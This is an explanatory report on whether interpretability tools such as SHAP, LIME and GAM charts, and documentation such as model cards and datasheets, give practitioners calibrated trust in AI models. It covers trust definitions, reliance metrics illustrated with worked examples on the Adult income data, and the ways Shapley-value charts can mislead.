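# Do interpretability tools and documentation checklists give practitioners calibrated trust in AI systems?

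## What calibrated trust means and which tools are meant to produce it

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. In this report, a practitioner is anyone who builds, evaluates, selects or deploys AI models as part of their work. Researchers have built two kinds of aid to help practitioners calibrate their trust. Interpretability tools show how a model produces its predictions. Documentation, such as model cards and checklists, records how a team made and tested a model or dataset and which uses it suits.

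Suppose a data scientist must decide whether to deploy a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was trained on Adult, one of the most popular datasets in machine learning. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the dataset to a 1994 US survey. It has 48,842 rows, apparently one per person, and 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The data scientist has a feature-importance chart, which ranks the attributes by their influence on the predictions, with capital gains and age near the top. There is also a model card, a short structured document about the model that lists its accuracy. In this example, the card gives the figures that Ding and colleagues measured for a standard statistical model on these data: 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

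The data scientist could draw the wrong conclusion from the card even though every number on it is true. The attributes at the top of the chart make sense, and the card shows no group for which the model does badly. But $50,000 was a high income in 1994, at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A rule that answered "below $50,000" for everybody would be right about 76%, 88% and 89% of the time for those groups. The model is nine percentage points more accurate than that rule overall, but only three or four points more accurate for the groups on which it looks best. Accuracy and fairness also depend on place, and either could rise or fall when Ding and colleagues trained models on newer census data from one state and tested them on another.

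### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. This simplifies a definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how pilots, plant operators and others work with automatic systems. Lee and See call trust an attitude, shaped by beliefs about a system that come from information and experience. The attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The resulting behaviour is reliance, which means acting on the system's output.

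People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it because workload, lack of time and the effort of using the system also affect reliance. Lee and See treat self-confidence as a separate factor, since people who trust themselves more than the machine tend to do the job by hand. A data scientist may deploy a model they doubt because the deadline is tomorrow, or not use a model they trust because they prefer their own judgement.

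Misuse is relying on automation when that is unwarranted. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Research on AI advice mostly uses terms that apply to single outputs, where over-reliance is accepting a wrong output and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is telling correct outputs from incorrect ones and acting accordingly.

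Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They add two properties, because trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Someone who feels fairly confident about every model, whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. In the income case, someone with highly specific trust would trust the model more for some groups of people than for others, and would trust it less as wages rose and $50,000 stopped being a high income.

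A person's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a trustworthy model as one that can keep a stated contract. The contract can be accuracy, equal treatment of groups, privacy or anything else the user counts on, so the question "do you trust this model?" is unclear unless it specifies the contract. The paper calls trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to change how well the model works and see whether the trust changes too.

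Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both a good interface and a good model. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. Some writers use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably, but the causal test requires more than a match between trust and trustworthiness, since a match can come about by luck and disappear with the next model.

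Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the model actually reaches its outputs and finds that it matches what they already consider sound reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from a record of behaviour, in tests or in use, and amounts to trust in the evaluation. The feature-importance chart in the income case could support intrinsic trust. The accuracy figures on the card could support extrinsic trust, provided the people in the test data resemble those the model will be used on.

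Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for AI systems. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means relying on their good will, not merely on their dependable habits. An AI system has no good will, so on this view people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it. The objection has force against describing AI as a partner or colleague, but much less against asking whether a practitioner's trust is calibrated. Lee and See's definition of trust does not require good will, and a reader who dislikes the word can substitute "expectation" and still ask whether the expectation fits the model's performance.

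### Four objects of trust

"Does the data scientist trust it?" is also ambiguous because "it" can refer to different things. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation tool LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Anyone who works through charts and documents also has to trust the chart or document itself and their own understanding of it.

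A practitioner can have good reason to trust an interpretability tool but not the model it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME's explanation deserved trust, and it gave good reason to distrust the classifier. A good model can also come with a chart that misdescribes it. Such a chart lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model did.

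Trusting a model overall does not justify trusting each of its outputs. An income model that is right 85% of the time is wrong about 15 people in every 100, and a practitioner cannot tell which 15 from the overall figure. A practitioner also cannot infer how the model behaves overall from one case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation can be accurate near a single prediction and still mislead about the model as a whole, because features that matter for one person may matter little in general.

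Practitioners can misread an accurate explanation of a sound model. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) shows a curve for age in which the predicted probability climbs steeply between 20 and 50. The curve describes the model's behavior, so a data scientist who takes it as proof that growing older causes people to earn more is mistaken, even though the chart is faithful and the model may be decent. Confidence in one's own reading is the hardest of the four to check, because neither the chart nor the card shows when the reader has misunderstood.

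### Interpretability tools and documentation

Some interpretability tools are glassbox models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly. Others produce post-hoc explanations, using a separate method after a model has been trained. Nori and colleagues released a glassbox model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, in a free software package. It is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so the explanation of a prediction is the sum that produced it. A model can be readable without losing much accuracy. On the Adult data, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, level with the best opaque models in the comparison, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still rates it as comparable to such models. LIME, a post-hoc method, makes many altered copies of an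 input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near the original case. SHAP, also widely used, divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values from game theory. LIME works on any model, but its explanations are approximations, and their faithfulness to the model is always open to question.

Documentation records information that people cannot get by inspecting a model's internals. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It covers who made the model and when, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data, the performance measures, and results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar record for datasets, modeled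 on the datasheet that comes with every electronic component. Its questions cover why the dataset was created, how it was collected, cleaned and maintained, and whether there are tasks it should not be used for. A documentation checklist is a list of questions a team must answer, or items it must tick, while building or releasing a system. Some checklists cover fairness, and others cover whether outsiders could reproduce a result.

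These proposals promised different things. Ribeiro and colleagues said that explanations would help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models, repair an untrustworthy model and see why it does not deserve trust, provided the explanations were faithful and intelligible. They wanted to correct practitioners' misplaced trust, as in the case of a medical model whose accuracy depended on patient ID numbers that happened to correlate with the diagnosis. This fault is hard to spot in raw data but easy to spot once the ID appears in a list of reasons. From the start, though, explanations were also meant to win trust. The same paper opens with the worry that people will not use models they do not trust, and it cites as encouragement the finding that explanations can raise acceptance of movie recommendations.

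Mitchell and colleagues claimed, more modestly, that model cards would reduce the use of models in unsuitable settings and help practitioners judge how well a model might work for its intended use, compare it with others and follow its performance over time. Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets to give people choosing a dataset the information they need for an informed decision, and to make people creating one reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms. They opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to reflect, and after trials with product teams they reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. A datasheet could therefore inform its reader without making its creator reflect, or the reverse.

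### Why higher trust is not success

Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." An example shows why. Suppose a data scientist reviews ten sound models and ten faulty ones, and deploys five of each. They have made ten correct decisions, by deploying five sound models and rejecting five faulty ones. If attractive charts then lead them to deploy eight of each, their trust has increased, but they still make ten correct decisions, deploying eight sound models and rejecting two faulty ones. If a faulty model in use does more harm than a sound one does good, the charts have made the overall outcome worse.

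An aid can therefore succeed by lowering trust. Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust among the proper goals of explanation, and distrust of the newsgroup classifier is an example. But a general drop in trust is no better than a general rise, because an aid should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health advice from language models, points out that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether.

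Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, write that higher trust is not inherently desirable. They criticize researchers for still often measuring trust as a general attitude without comparing it with the system's performance. (XAI, or explainable AI, is the research field that produces these tools.) *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and lists the idea that explanations calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This claim is too sweeping to hold for every tool and every user, but it identifies the right danger.

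### Why findings about lay users may not carry over

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, separated tests in which experts do their real task from tests in which lay people do a simplified one. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested several factors that may affect what kind of explanation a task calls for, and practitioners differ from the usual lay participant on at least three of them. A lay user typically has a short time to accept or reject one piece of advice. A data scientist deciding on deployment asks about the model as a whole, may have hours or days, and knows what a training set is. Data scientists can also query the model again, look at the data, or train another version, which most lay users cannot do.

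Practitioners' expertise changes how they interpret a number, but does not always improve the interpretation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites fieldwork in which business analysts took an accuracy score as a general sign of whether a model was good or bad, while data scientists took it as a sign of the kinds of error the model makes. The data scientists' interpretation helps only if the score contains that information. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) notes that even experts who helped to design an explanation method can greatly overestimate how well they understand it. Practitioners also face different stakes from participants in online studies, who usually risk little. Jacovi and colleagues argue that without risk there is no trust to measure.

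Direct evidence about practitioners is scarce. Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128 that tested their methods with people, about 0.7%. Their keyword search will have missed some, but they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. Many of the 128 used college students to evaluate tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Research that measures reliance carefully also studies mostly novices. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The other two studies had participants with experience of the domain or of AI.

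## How over-reliance and misplaced confidence are measured

### Trust questionnaires

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people. The best-known questionnaire has 12 statements, and a person rates each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

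Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built the questionnaire from people's understanding of words. They had 120 participants rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and 30 participants rate pairs of words for similarity. They then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. Because the participants rated words rather than a system they had used, Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal. They said it still needed a test in which researchers make a system worse and see whether people both rate it lower and rely on it less.

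McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, carried out part of that test. They gave 270 people a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant for choosing phone plans, which had worked either well or badly. Trust scores were higher when the system had worked well. For example, the phone assistant averaged 5.03 when it had found a good plan and 3.38 when it had found one with poor reception. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation. But participants read how well the system had performed, which a data scientist usually has to find out, and they didn't actually rely on any of the systems.

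Even a perfect trust questionnaire cannot show calibration by itself, because it doesn't measure the system's performance. An average score of 5 out of 7 may be too high for one model and too low for another, and no rule converts the score into an expected accuracy. A researcher who collects scores for several models of known quality can see whether trust rises and falls with quality, but not whether the level of trust is right. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, also concludes that a trust score cannot establish good judgement.

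The 12 statements also have weaknesses. They count familiarity as trust, so a data scientist who knows a faulty model well scores higher for knowing it. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the scale skews towards positive ratings. McGrath and colleagues found that the trust and distrust statements form two separate groups, although Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposites. A single average can therefore hide that a practitioner considers a model dependable but is still suspicious of its outputs, which is often sensible.

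People's self-reports also predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked 199 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed about half of them which words had influenced the AI. These explanations made participants nine percentage points more likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice, but average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups.

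### Counting what people do with advice

Most measures of reliance need two answers from each person, one before they see the AI's answer and one after. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell someone who followed the AI from someone who would have given the same answer anyway. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers in two or more steps.

In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI each judge whether 100 people earn more than $50,000. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Alone, the person would score 70 and the AI 80. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, only the 30 disagreements can change the result.

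Without explanations, the person switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 4 of the 10 where only they are right. With explanations, they switch in 18 of the 20 and keep their own answer in 2 of the 10. The table shows the common measures for both versions. Several formulas follow *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023).

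| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all cases | 78/100 = 78% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 90/100 = 90% | 96/100 = 96% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 20/30 = 67% | 26/30 = 87% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 16/20 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
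| Under-reliance rate | Correct AI answers rejected ÷ all correct AI answers | 6/80 = 7.5% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Own answers kept when only the person was right ÷ cases where only the person was right | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |

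With the explanations, accuracy rises by two points but RSR halves, because the person now catches 2 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 4. If all errors are equally serious, the explanations have helped slightly, although the person is now only as accurate as the AI alone. If the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, the explanations have done harm.

The explanations have not made the person better at telling good advice from bad either. Among the disagreements, the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice without explanations, and 90% and 80% with them, so the gap is ten points both times. Accuracy rises because the person accepts more advice and the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Someone who accepted advice at random at the same two overall rates would, on average, have gained the same two points of accuracy.

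*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on advice from an AI that combined several types of data. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

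The agreement fraction is the crudest measure in the table. In the illustration it starts at 70%, because the person and the AI agree in 70 cases before any advice appears. The switch fraction leaves those cases out, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the distance between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice measures influence regardless of whether the advice was good.

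Over-reliance rates need particular care because researchers divide by different totals, so the same person's behaviour can produce different rates. In the table, the rate when no explanations are shown is 80% of all the AI's wrong answers. If a researcher counts only the cases where the person was right at first, the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same six cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%.

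Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR as a pair, and neither means much alone. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and a person who always ignores it has the reverse. In their hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But RAIR in the same group was only 30%, so participants kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether they or the AI was right. With explanations, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR slipped to 69%. This is better evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad, although the rise in RAIR was barely statistically significant.

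### Three views of reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the measures into three views, which give the same behaviour different labels. In the traditional view, the label depends only on whether the AI was right and whether the final answer was right. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, also uses the person's first answer and covers only cases where that answer differed from the AI's. In the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, every combination is labelled by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. The table gives the labels, with the number of cases from the illustration in the last column.

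| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases without / with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not covered | Detrimental reliance | 10 / 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not covered | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 / 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 / 2 |
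| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 / 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 / 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 / 2 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not covered | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 / 0 |
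| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not covered | Beneficial reliance | 60 / 60 |

In the ten cases in the top row, the person was already wrong and the AI gave the same answer. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although the AI may have had no influence. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Excluding them makes RAIR and RSR cleaner measures of influence, but it leaves out the errors that neither the person nor the AI catches, which may matter most in practice.

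The dominance view covers every case, but its vocabulary is confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that the AI corrected a mistake, which most other researchers would call a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the dominance view's measures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome under two conditions, while the other views use simple proportions.

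Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The person in the illustration fails this test both times, scoring 78 and 80 when the AI alone scores 80. The participants in the hotel-review experiment also failed it, because their accuracy after advice was not reliably higher than before.

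Raees and Papangelis place ten of the 22 studies under the traditional view, ten under appropriateness and two under dominance. Sixteen studies reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. This imbalance matters because an aid that made people reject all AI advice would reduce over-reliance to zero.

### Accepting too much advice or the wrong advice

All these measures score a decision by its outcome. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases of a certain kind and a person in 60%, and the person follows the AI in a case where it is wrong. These measures count this as over-reliance, although following the AI was the sensible choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that researchers should judge reliance by what a rational person could have expected from the information available.

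When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to be following the advice too little. Yet researchers who break down the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this contradiction by assessing how much advice a person accepts separately from which advice they accept.

Their reliance level is the probability that the person ends up with the AI's answer, given that the two disagreed at first. In the illustration, this is the switch fraction. They then compare the person's score with several reference points:

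- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. In the illustration it is 80.
- The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case. Here it is 90, since both are wrong in ten cases.
- The restricted benchmark is the best score anyone could reach while accepting the AI's answer exactly as often as the person did.

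Reliance loss, the benchmark minus the restricted benchmark, measures the score lost by accepting too much or too little advice. Discrimination loss, the restricted benchmark minus the person's actual score, measures the score lost by accepting the wrong pieces of advice. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline, which is ten here, but the table shows them as numbers of cases. Its last column adds a person who always follows the AI.

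| | Without explanations | With explanations | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted in 30 disagreements | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Restricted benchmark | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Without explanations, the person accepts the right number of pieces of advice, 20 out of 30, and the whole loss of 12 cases comes from accepting the wrong ones. Telling this person to trust the AI less would not address the problem. With explanations, the person accepts six pieces too many, which causes most of the remaining loss.

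The fall in discrimination loss from 12 to 4 does not necessarily mean better judgement. As the last column shows, a person who follows the AI blindly has no discrimination loss, because accepting everything involves no choices that could be wrong. The two losses make sense only together, and it helps to check them against the difference between the rates at which a person accepts correct and wrong advice.

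Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted too much advice, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people see where an AI is likely to fail. LIME and SHAP instead describe how a model reaches its predictions.

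The benchmark of 90 assumes a person can always tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Nobody has that much information, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate. The method also assumes a person chooses one of two answers, and it does not show whether a bad choice came from misjudging the AI or oneself.

### Measures for people who judge whole models

Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but in ten of them the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI rather than a real one. Half of the studies acknowledged the limits of recruiting lay people or of using tasks that did not suit them.

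Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) suit studies in which each person receives many separate pieces of advice. A data scientist who must approve or reject a model often makes a single decision and has no earlier answer to compare it with. Researchers can partly fix this by asking for a verdict based on the accuracy figures alone, then showing the charts and asking again. They would still get only one pair of answers per participant for each model, whereas an experiment on advice gets dozens per participant.

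Language models pose a different measurement problem because an output can be partly right and a conversation has no clear moment when the user accepts an answer (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). A programmer, for example, may keep half of a suggested function and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output users keep in their finished work and whether they check it. They also propose studies that plant errors and plot how often people rely on outputs against how often those outputs are correct.

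Researchers can also plant faults in whole models. They might leave a telltale column, such as patient ID numbers, in the data, give data scientists an interpretability tool, and count how many report the problem. The detection rate is the number of faults found divided by the number planted. The study also needs to measure false alarms, because a participant who objects to every feature will find every fault. It needs a comparison group without the tool as well, since an experienced data scientist may spot the column in the raw data.

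The detection rate covers only the faults the researchers thought to plant. Participants who suspect a trick may look harder than they would in their ordinary work. A data scientist can also notice a fault, decide it does not matter, and approve the model.

Confidence is easier than trust to compare with performance if people state it as a probability. A researcher can ask a participant ten yes-or-no questions about a chart, such as whether a higher age raised a certain prediction, and how sure they are of each answer. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. A data scientist who is 80% sure each time and gets five of the ten right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. This subtraction is impossible if the researcher asks for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, as Schemmer and colleagues did, because a 6 doesn't correspond to any particular success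 rate.

An average can also mislead. Someone who says "50%" to every question and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the chart. Too much confidence on hard questions can also cancel out too little on easy ones. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, prevents this by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident data scientist, who scores 0.34, does worse than the one who always says "50%" and scores 0.25. Both measures require questions with known answers, which questions like "Is this model ready for use?" often don't have.

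Scrambled explanations test whether people respond to what an explanation contains or merely to its presence. Some participants see a tool's real output, and others see the output with its values shuffled. If both groups are equally confident, the content has made no difference. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind that Lai and Tan published in 2019. Lay participants accepted an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews more often with randomly highlighted words than with no highlighting, and more often still when the highlighting was real. So the mere presence of highlighting accounted for some of the extra acceptance.

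The results can be harder to interpret when the participants are practitioners. A data scientist who trusts a model because of its test results has no reason to trust it less when the chart is scrambled, though they should trust the chart less. Researchers therefore have to ask about the model and the chart separately. A drop in trust is also ambiguous, because participants may have noticed only that the scrambled chart looked odd, which doesn't show that they could have read the real one correctly.

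Researchers measure willingness to deploy by asking participants whether they would put a model into use, and why. Of these measures, it is the closest to a practitioner's actual decision. As with trust scores, researchers can judge calibration from the answers only if they know whether each model is fit for use and ask about both good and bad models. Small samples also make the results imprecise. If 10 of 20 data scientists would deploy a faulty model, the true share among similar data scientists could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%.

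Saying that one would deploy a model also has no consequences for the person answering. At work, a manager may overrule the data scientist, or a deadline may force the decision. A team may also reasonably deploy a model with a known flaw if it monitors the results and can withdraw the model quickly, so someone who understands the flaw may still answer "yes". Asking for reasons helps to distinguish that person from one who never saw the flaw, although people can give good reasons after the fact for a decision they made on impression.

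## What SHAP and GAM charts show and how they mislead

Data scientists often use charts to justify deploying a model. A chart of a generalized additive model (GAM) shows parts of the model itself, while a SHAP chart shows the result of a separate calculation. Even a careful reader can form a false belief from a correct chart of either kind.

### From a GAM to its curves

A GAM has this form:

g(E[y]) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

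Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The x's are one person's feature values, such as age and weekly working hours. Each f is a function of a single feature, and f₀ is a constant. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the features' contributions add up.

For yes-or-no outcomes, g usually converts the probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 1 to 73% and log-odds of 2 to 88%. Negative log-odds mean a probability below 50%.

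Suppose a GAM predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and its constant is −1.5 in log-odds, which is a probability of 18%. One person's age adds 0.6, their hours add 0.4 and their education adds 0.9. The total is 0.4, so the model gives them a 60% chance.

The chart for each feature plots its function as a curve, with the feature's value along the bottom and its contribution in log-odds up the side. The curves and the constant make up the whole model, so anyone can reproduce a prediction by reading one height from each curve and adding the heights to the constant. Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of features, which appear as heatmaps.

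The units are easy to misread. Education's 0.9 does not mean 90 percentage points, and its effect on the probability depends on when it is added. It raises the probability from 18% to 35% if it is added to the constant first, and from 38% to 60% if it is added last.

### From a black box to SHAP values

A black-box model is too complex to read in this way, so SHAP calculates contributions from the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. The Shapley value of feature i is:

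φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbol Σ means a sum over every group of features S that does not contain i, including the empty group. There are n features in total, and |S| is the number in S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the model's expected output given only this person's values for the features in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the expected output once feature i is added.

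If the person's feature values are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the expected prediction when i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley values and the average prediction always add up to the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division does this while also meeting two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. But many wrong divisions also add up to the right total, so a correct sum is no evidence that each feature's share is what the reader wants to know.

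Calculating SHAP values exactly is often impractical. The 14 features of the Adult income data can be combined into 16,384 groups, and 30 features into more than a billion. SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model, or estimates the values from a sample of groups.

### The charts that SHAP draws

The *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation explains one prediction by a model trained on 2,000 rows of the Adult data. The chart starts at the model's average output, in log-odds by default, and each bar moves the total up or down until it reaches the output for this person. Surprisingly, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers this person's predicted chance of a high income.

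A single-feature plot helps with investigation by showing each person as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the same example, the dots show that the model treats a small capital gain as a worse sign than no gain. The documentation does not explain why, and says that an answer would require a closer look at the data and more careful training.

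The global importance chart has one bar per feature. Each bar's length is the average of that feature's SHAP values across all people, ignoring minus signs. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues call this method makeshift in *Summarize with Caution* (2021), because SHAP's designers meant it to explain single predictions.

### Equal bars for different situations

Suppose features A and B carry the same information, such as a person's height in inches and in centimetres. Knowing either one raises the expected prediction by 10, and knowing both also raises it by 10. Whichever feature comes first gets 10 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 5, so each looks half as important as the information they share. A third feature that contributes 6 on its own would top the chart, even though height contributes 10.

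Two equal bars of 5 can also arise in other ways:

| Features known | A and B carry the same information | A and B carry separate information | A and B matter only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A data scientist who wants to drop feature B needs to know which column applies. Dropping B loses none of the effect if A carries the same information, half if the information is separate, and all of it if the features matter only in combination. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that SHAP values cannot distinguish features that work together from features that repeat each other, because the Shapley rule divides every joint effect equally among the features involved.

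Shapley values also depend on the number of columns in the dataset. Suppose features A and B matter only in combination and together raise the prediction by 12, so each gets 6. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, then A gets 8 while B and C get 2 each. The predictions are the same, but A now looks four times as important as B. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this effect in general form in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

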